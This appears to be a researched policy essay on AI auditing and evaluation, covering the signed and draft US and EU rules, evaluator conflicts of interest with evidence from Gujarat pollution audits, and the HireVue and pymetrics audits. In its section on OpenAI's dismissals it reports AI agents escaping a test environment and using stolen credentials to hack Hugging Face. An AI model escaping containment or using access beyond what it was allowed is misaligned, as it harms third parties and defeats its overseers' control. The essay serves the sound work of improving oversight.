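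The bill no longer included the commission when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". No developer or user of AI has to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, also describes the framework as voluntary.

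The signed law contains neither the defence nor the presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an auditor's check of the system against an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is much like what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do. The law also disclaims any state recommendation or endorsement of any AI system, and requires the agency to display a similar notice prominently on its website.

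The purpose of the audit also changed. Under an earlier draft of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an auditor would assess whether a system met the minimum safety, reliability or security requirements of state law. Under the final text, the auditor assesses the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply. A company with sound procedures could therefore receive a good report on a system that nobody had tested for safety.

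Little of the original licence remains, since passing no longer confers any legal right. Auditors may still benefit from the state's designation, and their reports may impress a jury. California will also have a list of officially recognised assessors, and CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. A later legislature could reward certification by attaching a legal protection to either list. Credit rating agencies similarly operated for about two decades before regulators wrote their ratings into rules.

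### Audits as a duty

Other American measures would make audits compulsory without giving companies any new right for passing them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several such bills, on the most advanced models, health care and companion chatbots, that at some stage would have required outside audits. By July 2026 none had become law with that requirement intact. The committee mainly blamed the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. Its evidence was a letter from trade associations that described the present auditing system as "virtually non-existent". Those associations were opposing an auditing bill at the time, so industry opposition may also have been an obstacle.

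Illinois went further in 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315. By July the governor had signalled plans to sign it. The bill requires large-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material departures and examines the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary of the report, and the state's Attorney General can see the full version. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

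The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have large developers hire, twice a year, an auditor licensed by a federal centre. The auditor would check whether the developer keeps to its plan and also whether the plan is adequate. Without the second check, a developer could pass by writing an undemanding plan.

| Measure | Is the check compulsory? | What a good result gives the company | What follows from a bad result |
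|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | No | A defence against claims for injury and damage | Ordinary liability |
| SB 813, May 2025 | No | A presumption that the developer took care | Ordinary liability |
| SB 813, as signed | No | Evidence that a court may weigh | No liability merely for missing a standard |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Proof that it has met its duties | A record of its departures, open to the Attorney General |
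| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, twice a year | Proof that it has met its duties | Possible referral for federal enforcement |

Requiring every large developer to be audited also makes an audit less useful as a selling point, because customers must read the findings to tell the companies apart. Under a voluntary scheme, an audited company stands out whatever the auditor found. The pre-release model review under the federal executive order of June 2026 is voluntary too, so a developer can take part to provide reassurance without risking a legal refusal.

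### A gate that can refuse

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a test with much more power. The essay, *Policy on the AI exponential*, from which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, compares AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if somebody designs or operates them badly. Amodei takes the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation safety regulator, as the model. A qualified third party would test every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers:

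- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control over AI systems;
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

The authorities would block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet high safety standards, so a pass would be a licence in the full legal sense.

Anthropic was more tentative in 2024. It expected testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought the right standards were not yet obvious and that people would have to find them by trying out prototypes. Amodei justifies moving on by arguing that dangers which used to be abstract are now "clearly here".

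The policy framework that the company published with the essay describes the evaluators' work in more detail. They would see the developer's full risk report and its most capable models, question the developer, and publish a review saying whether they agreed with its assessment of each risk. Governments could pay for this work directly or arrange a common fund, so that evaluators did not depend on a single developer. A critical review would still not amount to a refusal of permission. Someone with legal authority would have to decide, for example, how much help with a biological weapon is too much. The comparison with aviation is weakest here, because aviation regulators can base their standards on a century of crashes and inspections, whereas AI regulators would have to set some of theirs before the accidents they want to prevent have happened.

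The best argument for a gate is that tests change so little without one. In the study by Casper and colleagues, only one of 211 adverse findings about leading AI models led to binding action. If a regulator can stop a release, the company has to deal with a bad result. A gate also applies to competitors, so a developer that delays a dangerous model doesn't have to lose customers to a rival that skips the test. It also moves the final decision from a company that would profit from the release to an official who answers to the public.

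American developers can already release a model without anyone's permission. A law requiring models to pass a safety evaluation first could therefore, in its legal effect, only reduce or delay use. Any increase in use would have to come from the reassurance of official approval.

Such reassurance could be considerable. The four tests do not cover whether a model gives sound medical advice, treats job applicants fairly or is suitable for children. People harmed in those ways would still be complaining about a product that the government had cleared. The worry is greatest if nearly every model passes, because a pass then provides almost no information but still looks like approval.

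An official pass may also protect a company from lawsuits, depending on how lawmakers write the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device bars many injury claims under state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not prevent a patient from suing over an inadequate warning. The device law contained a clause displacing state requirements, and the drug law had no equivalent. Congress would face the same choice over AI. It could require a pass before wider deployment but leave liability as it is, so that a company remained responsible for harms the tests missed.

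These worries are about what a pass would mean, and lawmakers can address some of them by stating which risks the permission covers and keeping all other duties in force. They are weaker as arguments against requiring permission before release, because without that requirement the models would still reach the public and no official could stop them.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 creates a gate for particular uses of AI, but it lets companies operate much of that gate themselves. The Act bans a few practices and treats certain others as "high-risk", which means that a provider must show that its system meets set requirements before selling it. The high-risk category has two parts. One consists of AI in products, such as medical devices and lifts, that EU safety law already sends to an outside assessor. The other is a list of uses in eight areas:

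- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services, including credit and welfare benefits;
- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- the courts and democratic processes.

A provider shows that its system complies through a procedure called conformity assessment. It checks the system against requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, and compiles technical documents to support its conclusion. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and electrical goods, and in most of the listed areas registers the system in an EU database. The mark allows the provider to offer the system throughout the European market, since member states should not unjustifiably obstruct a compliant system. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

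In seven of the eight listed areas, the provider carries out this assessment alone. In biometrics, it can do so only if it has fully applied the relevant official European standards. Otherwise it must use a "notified body", an independent assessor designated by a national authority. A provider may also conclude that its system falls outside the high-risk category because it poses no significant risk, for instance if the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then record its reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exception.

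Whether the triage tool needs an outside assessor depends on which legal route applies. The Act lists emergency patient triage under essential services, and on that basis the company could assess the tool itself. But software that guides decisions about patients is often also a medical device, and EU medical device law would then normally require an outside assessor. A tool that ranks job applicants has no second route, so its maker can declare it compliant without any outsider examining it.

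A self-signed declaration gives a provider full access to the market, even though it gives a sceptical buyer little new information. A voluntary audit by a respected outsider may persuade buyers but confers no legal right. National authorities can later demand the provider's documents, order it to withdraw a system and impose fines, but the outside check, if there is one, usually comes after the system is in use.

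Under the Act, once the EU has formally published a European standard for one of the requirements, a system built to that standard is legally presumed to meet the requirement. Private organisations write these standards, so their documents also act as regulatory licences. Unlike rating agencies, these organisations do not decide whether a particular product passes, and the European Commission reviews each standard before it gains this legal effect.

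The Act originally applied the high-risk rules to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, with the standards behind schedule, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

Rights groups, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, object to the Act's high-risk category itself. They campaigned for bans on several uses that the Act instead lists as high-risk, such as lie detectors and similar tools for questioning migrants. They argue that listing a use this way accepts it, so a border agency that wants such a tool no longer has to defend using it and only has to show that the provider has completed the assessment.

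The text of the Act partly answers this. Its list covers these tools only where other EU or national law permits them, and the preamble states that the high-risk label does not make a use lawful. Removing lie detectors from the list would not have banned them, but would have exempted them from the high-risk requirements. Border authorities had shown interest in them before the Act existed, and an EU-funded project called iBorderCtrl had tested an automated lie detector for travellers.

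The complaint is stronger because the same Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer cannot make such a system acceptable by improving its accuracy. The Act instead lists the related tools that border agencies use on migrants and sets requirements for them. A provider that meets those requirements gains a CE mark to show its customers.

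## How payment and access shape what evaluators find

A company that assesses its own product, as the EU allows for many high-risk uses of AI, has a reason to pass it. Bringing in an outside auditor helps less if the company also chooses the auditor and pays the fee, an arrangement known as "auditee-pays". Even if nobody offers a bribe, an auditor who delivers bad news may lose the client to a more lenient rival.

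Some of the best evidence of how far payment can distort evaluators' findings comes from factories in western India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator, in which they changed how some auditors were hired, paid and checked.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

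Since 1996 a court order has required Gujarat factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the scheme that the researchers studied, the factory hires a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send their report to the factory and the regulator.

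The rules are strict on paper. The regulator must recertify each audit team every two years, and it can decertify auditors whose reports prove false. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants also had reason to fear a bad report, since the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of them in the year before the study.

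Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

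1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20 per cent of the readings again, typically about 10 days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

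Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare what the auditors reported with what came out of the chimneys and pipes.

The gap was very large for airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously, with 73 per cent of them between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Only 19 per cent of the re-checked readings fell in that range, whereas they would have shown the same cluster if plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because inventing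 a narrow pass was cheaper than taking a real measurement.

The reform removed most of the distortion. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, and a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.

| Measure | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
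| Extra compliant readings in audits compared with re-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average understatement of pollution, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant in the reformed group, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, and did so more often when an accurate report no longer lost them business.

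The plants also responded, and about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction came from cleaner waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11, although they give reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

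The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result had serious consequences. Adverse findings about AI models have seldom had serious consequences, so more honest evaluation might change developers' behaviour less than honest auditing changed that of Gujarat's factories.

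The four parts of the reform were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. It also cannot show whether the gains would have lasted beyond two years, since the re-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300.

### Shopping for a favourable rater

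A factory owner in Gujarat could look for an auditor willing to write a clean report and agree on its contents in advance. Companies that sell bonds usually pay for the bonds' credit ratings, so they can similarly find out which agency is likely to be most generous and hire that one, a practice called rating shopping.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to bias of this kind. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the grades that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The grades differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake, which is hard to explain as an honest difference in method.

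Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at one rating agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are investments that bundle many debts together. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with business, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. So the agency had the expertise to produce better ratings than some of those it sold. Earlier research found that ratings inform investors overall, but this bias can still affect individual ratings, especially when a large client wants a good one.

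The law can make shopping for ratings more profitable. The approval of the rating agency Dominion, for example, mainly helped issuers that it rated more generously than its rivals did, because they had one more agency to try. In 2008 New York's Attorney General reached an agreement with the agencies requiring that they be paid upfront. An agency that has already been paid loses less by giving a poor rating, but it may still lose the chance to rate the client's next bond.

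### What leniency does to a buyer's confidence

Suppose that a buyer thinks an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and will deploy it only if that rises to at least 80 per cent. There are two evaluators, and both pass 95 per cent of safe systems. The strict one also passes 20 per cent of unsafe systems, while the lenient one passes 60 per cent. The probability that a system is safe once it has passed is:

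strict evaluator: (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 83%

lenient evaluator: (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 61%

A buyer who can tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one will deploy only after a strict pass, but a buyer who can't, and who treats every pass as strict, will deploy after either. If 1,000 systems come to market and half of them are unsafe, the strict evaluator lets 100 unsafe systems into use and the lenient one lets in 300.

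Biased evaluation can block good uses of AI as well as allow bad ones, because buyers who suspect that some evaluators are lenient, but cannot tell which, have to trust every pass less. In this example, if more than about one evaluator in eleven is lenient, the average pass leaves a buyer less than 80 per cent sure that a system is safe, and a careful buyer should refuse all the systems. The makers of safe products then lose sales they deserve and have little reason to pay for a strict test.

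Shopping for an evaluator makes a pass weaker evidence of safety, even if every evaluator is honest. A developer might take its system to three strict evaluators, whose mistakes are independent, and publish a result only if at least one of them passes it. An unsafe system would then have a 49 per cent chance of earning a pass, and a safe one would almost always get one. A published pass should raise a buyer's confidence that the system is safe to only 67 per cent, but the buyer would have to know how many evaluators the developer had tried to make this correction.

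The Gujarat figures allow a rough version of the same calculation. Under the usual system, the re-checks found about 56 per cent of readings within the limits, while the auditors reported almost 85 per cent. Even if the auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, their reports of compliance were correct only about two-thirds of the time. On the same assumption, reports of compliance under the reformed system were correct about 92 per cent of the time. A buyer applying the 80 per cent rule should have ignored the ordinary audits but might have relied on the reformed ones.

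### Evaluators who depend on access

Transluce and some other evaluators of advanced AI do not charge the developer, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But they still need things that normally only the developer can provide, such as early versions of a model, training records, conversations with staff and permission to publish their findings. Unlike auditors in Gujarat, who could measure chimney emissions with a sampling kit, AI evaluators cannot examine a training run unless the developer gives them access to its files.

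Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant this kind of access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work, and whether the results are published. Readers who see only the published result cannot tell whether unfavourable findings were softened or withheld.

An evaluator that hopes to be invited back can soften a report without writing anything false. It might choose questions that the developer is happy to have answered, accept a week for work that needs a month, or describe a failure as an opportunity for improvement. It might also avoid comparing companies. Buck points out that easy comparisons can make developers less willing to share private information, and says METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is deliberately very hard to use for comparisons. Giving up comparisons may be sensible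 if it lets evaluators learn things that would otherwise stay secret, but the resulting report gives little help to a buyer choosing between two developers.

Evaluators also have difficulty deciding how to treat missing information. If an evaluator makes its best guess about what a developer withholds, a developer with surprisingly bad results does better by hiding them. If the evaluator assumes the worst, the developer can dismiss the assessment as ignorant. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that scored AI companies on safety, first gave Google a poor security score because the company had disclosed little about its security. Some people at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said this made the scores less credible to them.

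Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI shows how a contract can limit a developer's influence over what an evaluator reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports that set out its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

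The terms are stricter for information that OpenAI employees give Apollo. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. A careful reader will then know that something is missing, but not what it is or how serious it might be.

An evaluator could avoid these conditions by working only from public products and documents, but it would also see less. If an independent outsider passes 60 per cent of unsafe systems because it has no access to the evidence against them, its pass is worth no more than a biased insider's. A commenter on Buck's essay compares the assessor to someone whose sibling confides in them. Reporting serious wrongdoing ends the confidences, and staying silent makes the listener complicit. Buck replied that Redwood Research is mostly not in this position, because losing its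 official relationships with developers would set it back but not threaten its existence. The loss would be more serious for an evaluator whose main work has to be done inside the company.

Assessors can also have financial ties to a developer beyond fees. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But an assessment company's founders and investors could earn far more from a sale to the developer than from any fee, and a rule about fees would not cover such a sale.

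### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access also depends on the people inside a company who answer an evaluator's questions. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, and they and the company still disagree about why.

The background to the dismissals was an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a large group of the company's AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. The dismissals became public on 1 October. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also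 worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI says an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini about a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said what the violations were.

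The researchers give a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also deny leaking information to the press about a new type of model that would be harder to monitor. Their individual accounts differ:

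- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He adds that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email. The letter explains that she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.
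- Balesni believes that the company dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

The public evidence does not settle the dispute. OpenAI's explanation is too general for an outsider to check, and the researchers' letter gives only their side. The letter also says that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time", which might partly reconcile the accounts. A researcher could then sincerely believe that sharing something was allowed while a manager sincerely saw it as a breach.

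The case matters for evaluation whichever side is right, because employees who think they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator will probably say less. The evaluator then gets less information, even though its contract has not changed. Clear written rules on what staff may share would reduce this risk, and the researchers ask OpenAI for them.

Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing evaluators' access. OpenAI has not ended that work, since METR was among the four assessors it announced in November. But the access does look narrower than promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and NPR reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that pledge. Mowshowitz agrees but still welcomes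 the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it. No public evidence shows that the dismissals caused the narrower terms.

### Reputation, non-profit status and published criticism

Reputation gives evaluators some reason to be strict with the developers they depend on, since an evaluator known for false passes would soon have nothing worth offering to developers or the public. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that a reputation for accuracy earned auditors higher prices even in Gujarat. They also expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few auditors, as AI evaluation has today. But false readings were still common in Gujarat, and they conclude from recent American history that even very concentrated markets do not keep reporting reliable without oversight. Reputation is also a weak restraint if clients value leniency, because an auditor can then profit from being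 known as lenient.

A non-profit evaluator has no owners seeking profit, and may attract staff who care more about safety than about pleasing a developer. But if it exists to test the most advanced models, it cannot do much of its work without access from their developers, so it may have as strong a reason as a commercial firm to keep them happy.

The most persuasive reply is that evaluators do criticise developers in public. METR, for example, published a sharply worded review of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, and Casper and colleagues found more than 200 adverse findings in published evaluations. These examples show that developers cannot silence every critic, but they are weaker evidence about how much criticism remains unpublished. In Gujarat, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particle limit when the true figure was about 59 per cent, so an audit market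 can produce some adverse reports while hiding most violations. Nobody seems to have re-checked AI evaluators' work on a similar scale, so it is unknown whether a comparable bias exists in AI or how large it might be.

### Remedies and the Gujarat evidence

Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California's governor asked experts to recommend by November whether evaluators should have to work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

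Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to the risks of having companies pay their own auditors, and to the alternatives. They want people to urgently explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the problem at first hand but also have an interest in how governments solve it.

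Developers could pay into a common fund, or a government could pay, so that no evaluator's income depended on a particular client. The Gujarat reform did this, but Duflo and colleagues argue that it would achieve little alone. A plant that still chose its auditor could look for a lenient one, and auditors who didn't fear a re-check could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. The payment also has to cover the real cost of the work. For AI evaluators that already charge nothing, a pool could pay for more staff and computing, but they would also need a right to see the developer's models and records, much as the plants in the experiment had to accept their assigned auditor.

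**Random assignment** directly counters shopping for lenient evaluators, because a developer cannot reward leniency if it has no say in who comes next. It was probably essential to the success of the Gujarat experiment, although the experiment could not test it separately. It would be harder to apply to AI. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, all making standard measurements that take about a day. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise. A team that studies the internal workings of models cannot easily replace one that tests security, and either may need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. For instance, an official body could choose among the qualified evaluators every three years, so the developer still would not choose its own.

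**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before moving between an evaluator and a company it evaluates, to reduce the temptation to please a future employer. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, and OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors also cover them. Such moves are common in this small field. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. But their letter defends outside evaluators' access, so employees who come from an evaluator may also help it from inside the developer. The Gujarat experiment did not test cooling-off periods. The closest rule in the old system there, a three-year limit on auditing the same plant, did not prevent widespread false reporting. Cooling-off periods are unlikely to achieve much without other reforms, because the developer would still choose the evaluator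 and control its access.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with standards subject to government approval. They model it on the body the United States created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of public companies, which can investigate and fine those auditors. The Gujarat evidence supports this idea only if the overseer checks the auditors' work. Before the experiment, the regulator could already certify auditors and strike them off, but this made little difference because reviews of their reports were mostly a formality.

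The reformed system added re-checks and pay for accuracy. The pollution levels its auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, although this comparison over time is weaker evidence than the comparison based on random assignment. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms working under the usual system became more accurate after a recent re-check.

A body overseeing AI evaluations could have a second team repeat a sample of the tests on the same model, provided the developer had kept that version. It could pay more to evaluators whose measurements the second team confirmed. Broader judgements, such as whether a model would try to deceive its developer, would be harder to check because no instrument can measure the true answer. The overseer could examine the evidence and reasoning behind them, but it would need the same access to the developer as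 the original evaluator.

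## How a narrow finding comes to be read as general approval

Even an honest evaluator with full access can give people the wrong idea of a product. Suppose an auditor finds that version 3 of a hiring tool recommended men and women at similar rates among last year's applicants for sales jobs. This finding covers one version, one measure and one set of data. A hospital manager considering version 5 for hiring nurses may know only that the tool "passed an independent bias audit".

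A narrow finding can come to be read as general approval in four steps. The company and the auditor first agree on a scope that excludes most questions about the tool. The auditor then condenses several pages of results and qualifications into a sentence or two. The company's marketing staff quote the most favourable sentence. Finally, customers apply it to versions and uses that the auditor never examined, as when a police force relies on a test of a different facial recognition product. Everyone involved may believe they are reporting the result fairly.

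### The expectation gap

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit establishes and what the auditor thinks it establishes. An auditor who issues a clean report means only that the accounts follow the accounting rules and probably contain no errors large enough to mislead. Many people take the report to mean that the company is honest and financially sound, but a company with accurate accounts can still go bankrupt a year later.

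Some of the gap exists because people expect things no auditor could deliver, and better explanations might correct that. The rest exists because auditors do less than the public could reasonably ask, either through poor work or because their standards are too low, which clearer explanations would not fix.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made a broader criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997), written after auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor can rarely observe whether a hospital treats its patients well, so the auditor checks whether it has procedures for monitoring its own quality. Hospitals respond by producing procedures and records that are easy to check. Power argued that the audit can then reassure outsiders without informing them, so they stop asking about the treatment itself. When an audit misses a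 scandal, people usually demand more auditing.

Power interpreted how institutions behave but did not measure how often audits fail, and the argument does not fit every audit. The reformed auditors in Gujarat measured chimney emissions, and their reports were much more accurate. The criticism applies best where an auditor examines a company's paperwork but the public thinks the auditor has examined the product.

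### The HireVue audit

HireVue sells software that employers use to interview and score job applicants. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained to the federal consumer protection agency that the company's AI scoring was unfair and deceptive. According to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), HireVue denied breaking the law. In 2020 it brought in O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), led by Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of the careless use of algorithms.

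ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), which HireVue released in January 2021, concerns ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. The software analyses applicants' recorded answers and how they play short games, then scores each applicant in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability. In the case ORCAA studied, the top-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a client and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the system might fail them. It also reviewed the company's documents and listed the steps HireVue planned to take.

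The exercise led to at least one change. HireVue's software had been setting aside about 5 per cent of videos, those with too little speech, for a person to score. Minority candidates gave very short answers more often, so the software set aside more of their videos. HireVue began scoring short answers automatically, which closed the gap.

ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also stated several limits:

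- The audit was not comprehensive, and it left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict outcomes such as a client's sales.
- The case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.
- ORCAA checked whether the software gave the scores that trained reviewers or standard psychological tests would have given. This does not establish that people with high scores do the job well.
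- ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances about which fixes it had made.

In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable conclusion and said that ORCAA had examined the early-career assessment "as a representative use case". The word "representative" contradicted the auditor's own caveat, and a reader could reasonably suppose from it that the result held for HireVue's other products.

The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that many critics accused HireVue of a publicity stunt. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems for bias, complained that turning ORCAA's careful analysis into "marketing collateral" undermined the whole field. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a paper from the American think tank Brookings, adds that ORCAA worked from documents and did not independently analyse HireVue's data or models,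 and accuses HireVue of misrepresenting the audit.

HireVue replied that it had made the report available and that its press release had named the specific scenario. It also said that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case, and that they chose one that overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. This may explain the word "representative", and HireVue disclosed more than most of its competitors. But Brookings notes that HireVue required a non-disclosure agreement to read the report, so the caveats were much harder to obtain than the press release.

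Testing a hard case does not by itself show that the result generalises to HireVue's other assessments. ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a "challenging" example, and a supporter could also argue that a system that copes with a hard case should cope with easier ones. That argument would work if somebody had shown that the other assessments were easier, but Brookings thinks the audit missed the types of model most likely to be biased. ORCAA said it wanted a hard case because hard cases are more instructive, which is a good reason if the aim is to improve the product. An auditor who wants to describe all of a company's products needs a representative sample of them.

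### The pymetrics audit

The audit of pymetrics, another American hiring company, was much more thorough. Pymetrics has job applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, it trains a model on the gameplay of successful employees, typically 50 to 100, and recommends applicants who play in similar ways.

The company promised that every model would meet the four-fifths rule before release. Under this rule of thumb, American regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. Adverse impact means that a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a substantial disadvantage.

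Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, published in 2021, tested that promise by examining the company's source code and data in the summer of 2020. They asked five questions:

1. Does the code calculate the rule correctly?
2. Do the models use race or sex as an input?
3. Could a client get a biased model past the check by supplying distorted data?
4. Do safeguards exist against mistakes or misconduct by pymetrics' own staff?
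5. Could the way the company prepares its data, such as filling in missing values, make the check misleading?

The auditors tried to defeat the check with manipulated data and could not. But they found no technical barrier to prevent an employee from releasing an untested model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors judged reasonable. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they had stated.

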